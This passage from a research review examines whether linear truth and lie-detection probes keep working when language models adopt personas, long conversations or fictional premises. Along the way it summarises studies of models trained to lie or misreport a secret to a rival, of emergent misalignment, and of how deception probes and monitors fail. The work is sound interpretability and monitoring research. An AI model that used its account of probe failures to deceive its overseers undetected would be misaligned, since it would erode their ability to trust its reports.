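The reversals may mean that a conversation changes the model's assessment of what is true. Two findings support this interpretation. The model's answers change along with the readout, and the readout is reversed from the first layers where truth can be decoded. But in the argument, where the readout alternates, the model would have to change its assessment every time the speaker changes. Default belief in the sense used here can't have changed, because it is measured outside the conversation and a conversation doesn't alter the model's weights. The experiments don't rule out, though, that the model adopted a new assessment for the rest of the conversation.

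Another possibility is that the probe reads what the current role would consider true. The opposite-day examples don't rule this out, because someone playing opposite day knows the real answers and says the reverse. Let *g* be +1 if the current role would consider an answer true and −1 otherwise. In an empty prompt, *g* equals *r*, and it plausibly does on opposite day too. So although the refitted probe has learned to disregard the answer the game calls for, its training data never separate the role's beliefs from actual truth.

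After the chakra conversation, *g* and *r* differ on claims about chakras but still match on the claim that sound can't travel through a vacuum. A probe with more weight on *g* would reverse on chakras but not on sound, as Lampinen and colleagues observed. This also explains why training on opposite day made so little difference.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that this kind of ambiguity can reverse a probe almost completely. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. For allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. In versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, a probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had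 about twice as many training examples, and it may have found a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than anything like a judgement. Still, the experiment shows that the true bit can remain in the activations when a probe's readout is reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues don't report the corresponding test for their conversations. It would require training a new probe on questions about chakras or similar topics inside such conversations, with labels for what is actually true. If this probe worked on new questions and new conversations, the activations would contain the true answer even while the model gave the role's answer.

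*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a probe trained at the start of a conversation will keep tracking truth. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. When Qwen2.5-7B kept a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model ended up with. On questions left out of the probe's training, the result held for this model but not for four others, so it can't be a general rule.

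The third possibility is that the probe is being applied to texts too unlike those it was trained on. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. Adding a fixed phrase at the end improved the transfer considerably. Contrast-consistent search had a similar problem in Gemma. Out of 100 runs of the method, Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 whose probes correctly classified at least 90% of the held-out generic questions in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

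Length alone can't explain the reversals in the main experiments, though, because the regression probe still classified generic questions correctly at the same point in the same conversations. A probe that had merely stopped working would also be more likely to produce a margin near zero than a clearly negative one. But a probe can fail systematically when one feature changes, as happens with negated sentences in early layers. If the training texts never include a role with mistaken beliefs, a conversation that introduces one could make the probe fail in the same way. The second and third explanations may therefore describe the same failure, and together they fit the results better than a lasting change in the model's assessment.

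Role-play doesn't reverse every probe's readout. Von Klinski and colleagues gave the same Gemma 3 27B a one-line persona instead of a long conversation. Their probe, trained partly on instructions to give the wrong answer, still separated true from false replies under the persona prompt, with an AUROC of 0.900. Its readout mostly followed the model's default beliefs, even though its training data leave the same ambiguity between the role's beliefs and actual truth. The probe also reads a different token, at the end of the reply, so the difference from Lampinen and colleagues' results may come from the probe as well as from their longer conversation.

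## Role-play: the persona's beliefs and the assistant's

When a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, a probe could read either the character's assessment of the claim or the assistant's. The character takes the claim to be true, while the assistant, asked the same question without the role, says it is false. If the probe follows the character's assessment, it will give the false reply a high score.

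Von Klinski and colleagues judge replies by the assistant's beliefs, so a reply that contradicts the model's default belief counts as a lie even when it suits the role. This is a strange use of "lie", since an actor who speaks his lines isn't lying, and they accept that such replies aren't clear examples of deception. They count them anyway because the user reads the same falsehood whatever led the model to write it. Judging by the persona's beliefs would also miss some deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) mentions that a model might deceive someone by switching to an ignorant persona, in which case no persona ever lies.

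### How firm the assistant's assessment is

Von Klinski and colleagues measure default belief under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They therefore compare all other personas with the assistant, which is itself a character that the model learned in training.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports an experiment in which the model was trained on documents that described Qwen3 as believing a false claim. The model then acted as though it believed the claim, but only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. Its answers as Qwen3 thus partly reflected what it had read about Qwen3. This matters little for elementary facts, such as whether the Earth is round, because the assistant's answer hardly depends on what it is called.

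This problem is more serious for models that researchers have trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If a model has come to accept the false claim, a probe that scores the claim as true is measuring the model's belief correctly, but the researcher will wrongly record a failure.

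Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and wrongly when it mentions Bob. The answers for Alice provide a check on what the model can get right. Probes for the right answer mostly kept working in Bob's prompts. The right answer could also still be read from the final layer, where a probe trained on Bob's prompts with correct labels reached an AUROC of about 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 in Alice's prompts.

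Probes fitted to Bob's wrong answers in his own prompts didn't switch to the model's output in Alice's prompts either. So both sets of answers seem readable whichever name is in the prompt. But Bob's answers follow simple rules. For instance, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive ones. A probe can detect such a word even if the model doesn't represent what Bob thinks.

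Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect the role instead of the truth. They collected the scores of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far a new question's scores lay from that distribution. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94, although the detector was fitted without any examples containing Bob. A monitor could use the distance as a warning that the model is no longer answering as usual, even without identifying which answers are wrong.

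### Historical figures and the beliefs of their time

Bob is a keyword with a rule for making mistakes. A historical figure has a whole set of beliefs, many of them correct, and a model has read a great deal about them. Sturgeon and colleagues used fifteen such personas, ten of them individuals such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five of them types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each of several categories, four of which form a crossed dataset:

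| | The persona would accept it | The persona would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True today | era-true | era-disbelieved |
| False today | era-believed | era-false |

"The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is an era-believed statement for Darwin. The main comparison is between the era-believed and era-false statements in the bottom row, which cover the same topics. Both kinds are false today, so if the persona raises the score of only the era-believed ones, actual truth can't be the reason.

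Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in four ways. They described the person in a system prompt, put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life into the context without giving the name, fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, or used a more intensive method called Open Character Training. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the persona in 100% of its answers with the system prompt, in 98.4% after fine-tuning on the 300 answers, and in only about half with the biographical questions.

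The truth probe was built from plain true and false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues put each test statement in the user's message, applied the probe at the statement's last token, and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After the fine-tuning on 300 answers, era-believed statements averaged 0.43 in Llama and era-true ones 0.86. The era-believed average had already been about 0.38 before the model took on any persona, perhaps because an obsolete theory is more plausible than an invented one. Fine-tuning raised it by only 0.05, so the score of 0.43 doesn't mean that the persona brought the model halfway to accepting the aether.

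The paper also gives a much larger number for the same models, a "protection gap" of 0.93. This is the change in the score of era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones:

$$\text{gap} = (EB_{\text{after}} - EB_{\text{before}}) - (EF_{\text{after}} - EF_{\text{before}})$$

The gap can be large even if scores for era-believed statements don't rise. At layer 30, for example, the unscaled score fell by 0.07 for era-believed statements after fine-tuning and by 1.67 for era-false ones, a gap of 1.60. Scores for plainly true statements also fell, by 2.55, so a large part of the movement was a general shift unrelated to truth.

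The two figures also seem to be in different units. The gap of 0.93, from layer 56, appears to be in the probe's raw output, which has no upper limit. An increase of 0.93 could move a statement's score from −4 to −3.07, which would raise the probe's probability that the statement is true from about 2% to about 4%. On the scale from 0 to 1, using a probe retrained on each fine-tuned model, the gap is +0.08 at layer 30 and about −0.03 at layer 56. The system prompt without fine-tuning produces a raw gap of 0.86. The fine-tuned models also ran with such a prompt, so the fine-tuning probably added little.

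The persona therefore has some effect on how the model processes claims that suit it, but the effect is far too small for the model to represent those claims as true. Part of the effect isn't specific to the persona. In Llama, 32 biographical facts about the right person gave a raw gap of 0.88 at layer 30, while facts about other historical figures gave 0.67 and general encyclopedia-style facts gave about 0.33. In Qwen 3 8B, though, only the facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

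The results from layer 30 are also less trustworthy than those from layer 56. The probe was trained on raw text, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that in Llama its performance falls to chance on statements in chat format between layers 24 and 30. At layer 56, it reaches an AUROC of 0.92 on such statements.

### Standing by a false claim

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour. They put an era-believed claim into the model's own reply and had the user answer, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama with persona fine-tuning defended the claim 14.2% of the time. Often it withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. It defended era-true claims 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't simply giving way to every challenge. In a second test, the user asked a question whose answer depends on the era-believed claim, and the model reasoned from that claim in 34.5% of cases.

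Two other kinds of training had stronger effects. In one, Open Character Training, researchers write a short description of the persona's voice and worldview, and another model produces answers that fit this description. The researchers then train the original model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, and finally train it on descriptions of itself that it wrote in character.

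The other kind produces emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions, although no one had asked it to play a role. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Training | Change on the 0-to-1 truth scale | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
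|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Qwen 3 8B showed the same order in the first column, with values of 0.04, 0.089 and 0.15. Sturgeon and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. Having fewer training examples doesn't explain the weak effect of persona fine-tuning, because emergent misalignment still had the greater effect on Llama when both had the same number.

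The rows aren't fully comparable, though. The figure for character training is the gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30, which is a different measurement from the +0.05 above it. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, not from obsolete science. For conspiracy theories, including the claim that the Moon landing was staged, the rise was 0.16.

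The behavioural test is also less informative for emergent misalignment than it seems. The 56% covers thirteen categories of false statements, and the rate was high in all of them, including simple errors of fact, whose probe scores had risen by only about 0.01. A model that defends a claim about as firmly when the probe classifies it as false may just have become less likely to back down from any claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and call the effect general rigidity.

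The best evidence of a change in both directions comes from character training. In Llama, claims that people believed in the persona's era moved towards "true", and modern facts that people of that era rejected moved towards "false". The models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. However, the probe from the original model didn't confirm the second movement. The researchers also ran these models with the persona's system prompt, so testing whether the default belief had changed would require removing that prompt and asking the plain assistant.

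### True and false answers under one persona prompt

Sturgeon and colleagues supplied all the statements for their probes. Von Klinski and colleagues argue that this leaves it unclear whether the model would have made these claims, so they instead collected models' own answers. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the plain assistant and once in a role, for a total of 8,916 answers.

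There are fifteen roles, five from real life (such as an astrologer), five from history (such as a phrenologist) and five from fiction (such as a wizard in the world of Harry Potter). The prompts are as short as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" and don't tell the model what to answer. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, the assistant said the landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it. Llama judged whether each pair of answers clearly disagreed, both for its own answers and for the Gemma models', and one of the researchers then reviewed every question. They kept a question only if it passed for all three models, so the data leave out questions on which a persona hedged.

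The researchers also placed both answers after the conspiracy theorist's prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the prompt. In this setup, the true answer goes against the role and is less likely than the false one, so a probe that tracks the role should rank the false answer higher.

They tested eight earlier probes and adapted one of them to chat, so the table has nine rows before their own. The probes differ mainly in their training data:

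- Two use the same true and false statements, once as plain text and once as the assistant's replies.
- Two compare a model under instructions to be honest with the same model under instructions to be untruthful or dishonest. One of them finds its direction without labels.
- One uses short scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive.
- The probe from *Did you lie?* asks the model that question after its reply and reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".
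- One uses a large set of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.
- Two come from a single question each, "Are you a helpful AI?" and "Are you being deceptive?"

The first two columns of results give the AUROC on Llama for the role-play answers, averaged over the fifteen personas. The last three columns come from tests in which the true answer is the less likely one, contradicts the persona's belief, or breaks an instruction.

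| Probe's training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, with labels | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
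| Honest or untruthful instructions, without labels | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Scenes with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
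| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe changes most between the first two columns. This makes sense if the model answers the follow-up question in character, because a conspiracy theorist who believes the landing was faked is lying when he says it was real. When the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the same probe scored 0.991. This also rules out the explanation that the probe fails whenever the model is given an answer it didn't write under the current prompt.

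The Gemma models had even larger reversals. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 1.000 to 0.171. On Gemma 3, the probe trained without labels on honest and untruthful instructions fell from 0.982 to 0.201. A developer who tested these probes only on answers under their original prompts would have thought them nearly perfect.

### What the earlier probes were tracking

The three right-hand columns show tests meant to find out why the probes fail. In the likelihood test, a game rewards wrong answers until the model expects them. The compliance test asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets and compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. Every earlier probe scored "[11]" higher except the one from "Are you being deceptive?", which is unreliable elsewhere.

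In the persona-belief test, the system prompt assigns the model the role of Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and lets the reply agree or disagree with her. The probe then compares the answers 42 and 13. This design separates the role's beliefs from actual truth, which the opposite-day training in Lampinen and colleagues' study of conversational flips did not do. It also separates the role's beliefs from obedience, since Nora's opinion isn't an instruction.

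In this test, the probe trained on true and false chat replies scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4. The statements and fitting procedure were the same for every model, yet the probe always agreed with Nora in one model and with arithmetic in another. So the training data does not always determine which of the two a probe follows.

Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that likelihood and compliance explain at least part of the failure under persona prompts. These two factors can't explain all of it, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.990 or more on all three tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Conversely, on Llama, the probe from replies to the same prompts almost always favored compliance over truth in the bracket test but kept an AUROC of 0.901 under persona prompts. Brackets may be a poor model of how a role constrains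 an answer.

### A probe that learned from disobedient answers

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training examples are ordinary statements and a third are their negations. The rest are yes-or-no questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. For example, the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, and the system prompt tells the model to say "No" whatever the question. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as honest. The model assigns the obedient answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability, so a probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would get all of these examples wrong.

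Where the probe reads the activations also matters. The earlier probe for plain statements reads the last token of the statement. Reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn instead raised its AUROC on role-play from 0.628 to 0.900. Putting the training statements into chat format made little further difference on role-play, but adding the forced wrong answers raised the role-play score to about 0.98 and the compliance test score from 0.105 to 1.000. Forced answers about cities and Spanish words gave practically the same result, so the improvement wasn't due to the chemical symbols.

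The perfect scores on the three special tests aren't surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to break those links. The role-play result is more impressive because the probe's training data contained no personas, astrology or disputed history. With both answers under the persona prompt, the probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on the other Gemma model. The probe trained on replies to the same prompts did slightly better on Gemma 3, at 0.934.

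Von Klinski and colleagues improved the probe by changing its data. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) instead examines whether probes aimed at the model's persona state carry over to new situations better than probes trained directly on its activations.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues report that role-play hardly changes the model's representation of truth, while von Klinski and colleagues report that truth probes often fail under role-play. Both can be right, because a probe can fail even when the representation it was meant to read is intact.

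The probe in the first row of the table is the most similar to Sturgeon and colleagues' probe. It also learned from plain statements, and it did little better than chance on role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues read it at layer 18 of Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their own probe was useless in chat format at some middle layers but worked at layer 56, so the choice of layer may explain part of the poor result. The much better score at the end of the turn also suggests that it matters where the probe is read, since the information was present at a different position.

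The statements also differ in whether the model is evaluating a claim in the user's message or has made the claim in its own reply. This seems to matter less than one might expect, since Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they rescored the statements as the assistant's replies, although someone else had still written them.

A more important difference may be which questions and statements the researchers kept. Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the plain assistant got wrong and every answer that hedged. Sturgeon and colleagues labelled their statements by modern consensus and didn't check each one against the model's default belief, so their era-believed statements may include some that the model is unsure about. Sturgeon and colleagues also report average scores, whereas von Klinski and colleagues report how often a true answer outranks a false one. With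 averages of 0.43 for era-believed statements and 0.86 for true ones, the two sets of scores could be well separated or overlap considerably, depending on their spread.

### What survives the role

The new probe's results make it unlikely that a model under a short persona prompt has a single readout of truth that follows the persona. If it did, no probe trained on ordinary facts could have ranked the assistant's answers above the persona's in the persona's context. The activations still distinguish what the assistant would affirm from what it would deny. This could equally be a distinction between what is actually true and false, because the assistant's answers match the truth on every question in the data.

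A probe may be able to read the persona's assessment too. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one to tell era-believed from era-false statements. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction. But it could have learned to tell obsolete science from invented claims, which doesn't require the model to represent what Darwin thinks. Von Klinski and colleagues' answers would allow a better test, in which a probe for what the current persona accepts has to work on personas left out of its training.

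The probe could also succeed on the shared persona prompt by responding to style rather than belief. The true answers all come from the assistant and the false ones from the persona, and *The Geometry of Lies* notes that roles differ in style as well as in honesty. "The overwhelming evidence and expert consensus confirm" sounds like an assistant, whether or not the claim that follows is true. The probe's training data contain no such contrast in style, so the probe is unlikely to have learned one directly, but its direction could still overlap with one for style. Having the conspiracy theorist state some true answers in his own voice, and the assistant some false ones in its voice, would settle whether the probe is responding to style.

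The probe also reads the activations after the reply is complete, so it can't show whether the model had already worked out the assistant's verdict while writing that the landing was faked, or did so only at the end. Von Klinski and colleagues didn't change the activations along the probe's direction, so their results can't show whether the verdict influences what the model says next. They also tested only single questions, so the personas had no long conversation in which to become established.

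The new probe did much worse on some personas than the averages suggest. On Gemma 3, its AUROC with both answers under the persona prompt was 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist but only 0.693 for the wizard, whose questions include whether a winged horse is a living animal. In all three models, the lowest-scoring persona was a fictional one. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have been trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds have become entangled with facts about the real one.

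## Fictional worlds that contradict stored facts

Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models have entangled facts about fictional worlds with facts about the real one. If so, it helps to know which part of following a story goes wrong. A model that reads a novel in which the Moon landing was a hoax needs three abilities. It has to track the state of the novel's world, such as who knows about the film set and where the reels are now. It has to let that state override the history it learned in training when a question is about the novel. It also has to be able to recover that history afterwards.

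A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It might correctly identify where a character hid the reels but still write, in the middle of the story, that astronauts had walked on the Moon. Or it might stay consistent with the novel throughout and later repeat the plot as fact in a history essay.

### Tracking the state of a described world

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether a model represents the situation a text describes, including facts the text doesn't state. For example, if a chest contains only a key and someone takes the key, the chest is empty. They used BART and T5, older models with an encoder that reads the whole input at once, so the vector for an early word can contain information from later ones. They trained both models further on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured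 liquids, and on transcripts of text adventure games.

For the liquids, a linear probe predicted each beaker's final contents from the model's representations of the words that give its initial contents. It was right for about 75% of beakers in both models, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing had changed and 65% for a probe on an untrained network, so the advantage is modest. In the games, the probe for T5 was entirely correct for 97% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 82% for always guessing the most common state.

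Their intervention is better evidence that the models use this information. They took two texts with the same beakers, one ending with the first beaker emptied and the other with the second emptied, and copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first. Neither text left both beakers empty, but if the vectors hold the state, the model should now continue as though both were empty. Copying the vectors raised the share of next instructions consistent with two empty beakers from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART.

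Feng, Russell and Steinhardt returned to the idea in *Monitoring latent world states in language models with propositional probes* (2025). Current models process text from left to right and may handle the task differently. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts that describe changes to the contents of several boxes. Probes on the last token of Llama-3.1-70B couldn't reliably recover the contents of all the boxes. This is consistent with a model that stores each piece of information at the tokens where it appeared and works out an answer when a question requires it.

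Like statements about Peter Pan, these descriptions of beakers and boxes contradict no facts the model has stored, so none of this work can show whether a model represents what is true in a story separately from what is actually true. A model that kept a single record of what is true, and overwrote it with each new sentence, would do just as well.

### Following a text that is false

Models are good at staying faithful to a false text when they only have to describe it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared what models wrote from factual, fictional and counterfactual versions of the same 912 items. A judge model rated how faithful the outputs were to the input on a scale from 1 to 5, and the scores averaged 4.49 for factual input, 4.46 for fictional and 4.44 for counterfactual. A second judge found a larger penalty for counterfactual input, 0.18 points,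 but the researchers considered that judge less reliable.

Reasoning from the text seems to be harder. *MemoReason* (2026) builds factual and fictitious documents from the same templates, so the document structure and question logic stay the same. Models perform worse on the fictitious ones. Earlier comparisons often rewrote the passages, which can also move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists "premise drift" among the recurring faults in long answers to "what if" questions.

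How well known a fact is also affects whether a model follows a text that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when the text directly conflicts with the model's own answer, the odds that the model follows the text fall by 31–40% for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the fact's popularity. A model should therefore be less likely to follow a novel that changes the facts of the Moon landing than one that changes those of a minor treaty.

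### A knob for text or memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for where in its computation a model chooses between the text's answer and the one it remembers. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The right answer to "What is the capital of France?" is Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. They count a pair of prompts as correct only if the model gets both right, so a model that always copies the text scores zero. After fine-tuning on the task, versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B scored 85–95%.

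Because the two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction, Minder and colleagues could use an interchange intervention, copying the attention outputs at the last token from one prompt into the other over different ranges of layers. In Llama, copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the text's answer didn't become likely until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry information about which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer. When the researchers kept the instruction fixed and varied the answers, they couldn't transfer either kind of answer without including layer 24.

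They then looked for a single direction *u*, of length one, in the residual stream after layer 16. They trained it so that replacing only the part of the activation along *u* with the corresponding part from the other prompt would produce the other prompt's answer. Once they had it, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

The first two terms are the formula for ablation, and the third replaces what ablation removed with a chosen value *c*. Minder and colleagues used *c* = 6 to select the text and *c* = −6 to select memory. If an activation's value along *u* is 2, selecting memory changes that value by −8, to −6, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

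In the fine-tuned Llama, this gave the right answer to both versions for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% for written instructions. The same direction also worked in the ordinary Llama assistant, which had not been trained on the task. It reached 73% there without any examples, far more than written instructions did. In the base model it failed completely without examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it did better than in the fine-tuned assistant. The fine-tuning therefore probably used something the model already had. Minder and colleagues found corresponding directions in Gemma and Mistral.

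A false text, such as the one with "London", evidently doesn't stop the model from retrieving the fact it contradicts from its weights. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) had already trained T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. On passages with altered facts, the 11-billion-parameter model's two answers matched in only 18% of cases. Getting this result required training on passages that don't contain an answer as well as on altered ones. With training on altered passages alone, the answers matched in 92%.

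### Whether models use such a direction by themselves

Setting a value by hand shows that it can change the model's answer, but not that differences in that value explain the model's ordinary choices. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether they do by varying how reliable a false claim sounds. One prompt reads "The grass is definitely purple", and another presents the claim as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the text in 90% of the confident prompts and 14% of the rumours.

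Shih and colleagues found a direction for stated authority from prompts in which the text was correct. At eight layers, they then swapped the values along this direction between confident and hesitant versions of the same false claim. This closed 68% of the gap between the versions in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while random directions closed almost none. These figures add the effects of both swaps, confident to hesitant and the reverse, so a single swap in Qwen closed only about a third of the gap on average. That still shows that the model uses this signal, along with others.

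The direction for colours closed only 8.5% of the gap on questions about what things are made of, while a direction learned on those questions closed 57%. In another test, with facts about states and countries, a probe could decode the stated authority almost perfectly, yet changing it at any single layer hardly affected the answers. These results make it less plausible that one knob works for every subject, although stated authority may be only one of several influences on the choice Minder and colleagues control.

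Searches for individual attention heads have given less stable results. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads promoting the text's answer can start promoting the remembered answer when the conflict changes slightly.

### When text and memory both contribute

In a story where Paris is in England, a baker in Paris presumably takes pounds. To infer this, a model has to combine the story's claim that Paris is in England with its stored knowledge that England uses pounds. On Lewis's account of fiction, questions about a story normally require this combination, because facts about the real world fill in what the story leaves open.

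A single dimension can't represent this properly. Suppose that *t* is the text's contribution to an answer, *m* is memory's, and the value along the direction is *t* − *m*:

| Case | t | m | t − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows a false text | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The model ignores the text | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Text and memory both contribute | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither contributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two cases are opposites but get the same value. Changing the weights would only move the problem to other cases, because any weighted sum gives the same total for some different pairs of *t* and *m*. A choice between two conflicting answers hides this, because one contribution always has to outweigh the other.

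Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, therefore fitted two directions at right angles to each other, one for the text and one for memory. They used the same three model families as Minder and colleagues and four sets of questions, including some where the text supports what the model remembers and some where the answer needs both. Along a single direction, the values for these different cases overlapped and averaged close to zero. Two directions accounted for nearly all of the variation. The two values can then vary separately:

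$$h' = h - (u_t \cdot h)\,u_t - (u_m \cdot h)\,u_m + t\,u_t + m\,u_m$$

In 83–96% of cases, the models gave the same answer with *t* and *m* set by hand as they did under a written instruction to use the text, memory or both. Cases where the text and memory agree are a weak test, because all three instructions lead to the same answer. The two datasets in which conflicts are the most common case are a better test, and there the answers still matched 83–93% of the time.

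Islam and colleagues also tracked the values for memory and the text while Llama wrote explanations of its answers. Memory's value was slightly higher for most of an explanation. At the final answer, the text's value was higher when the text and memory conflicted, and memory's was higher when they agreed. The gap in memory's favor was larger in passages that the source document didn't support. Lowering memory's value and raising the text's reduced the number of responses with unsupported claims from 243 to 193 out of 450.

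This account suits fiction better than a single knob does, because a model can take the country from the story and the currency from memory. But the two values measure only how much each source contributes to an answer, not whether the answer is true in the story or in the world. Islam and colleagues also didn't test them on stories.

### Recovering the facts afterwards

Lampinen and colleagues' truth readout barely changed after a science-fiction story, which suggests that stored facts remain available once a story ends. Other evidence concerns what happens to a fact while a false claim still applies.

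In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. They read its activations with a "Jacobian lens", which translates an activation from a middle layer into the words it would make more likely at the output. While the model processed replies that assumed the false fact, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared much more strongly than in a baseline with no supplied fact. The replies came from a retrained version of the model, because the original's replies rarely present such a fact as the model's own knowledge. When they do accept the fact, they almost always attribute it to the prompt.

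Training can remove this reservation. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about ten thousand false facts, with a tag before each document stating its fact. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of replies that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%, and the lens showed words for falsity about as rarely as it does for true facts. The lens had been fitted to the original model, so it might work less well on the retrained one. But it still detected falsity in models fine-tuned on a different false fact, so a poor fit is an unlikely explanation.

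The retrained model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". A model can therefore lose the internal mark on a particular false claim and still distinguish fact from fiction in general. It could know that Hogwarts is fictional, for example, and still absorb a false claim about the Moon landing from a novel.

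The reverse can also happen, when a model treats something it learned in training as fiction. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model that had learned from further training that the official language of Japan is Swedish. Asked for the official language of the country of the author of *Naruto*, it produced "Swedish", then added that in reality the language is Japanese. In another example, it raised the possibility that a marriage it had learned about in training was fictional. The researchers count these as failures because they wanted the model to adopt the new facts. The same behaviour would be right for a reader of fiction, because the model has both values and assigns one of them to reality. These are individual examples and don't show how often this happens.

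### Story-like text and stable worlds

A model might also have an internal signal that it is processing a story. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for one in GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored texts from 1 to 5 on how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another and how vividly the text builds a world, and called the average "narrativity". They then selected the attention heads, neurons and features whose activity rises with this score.

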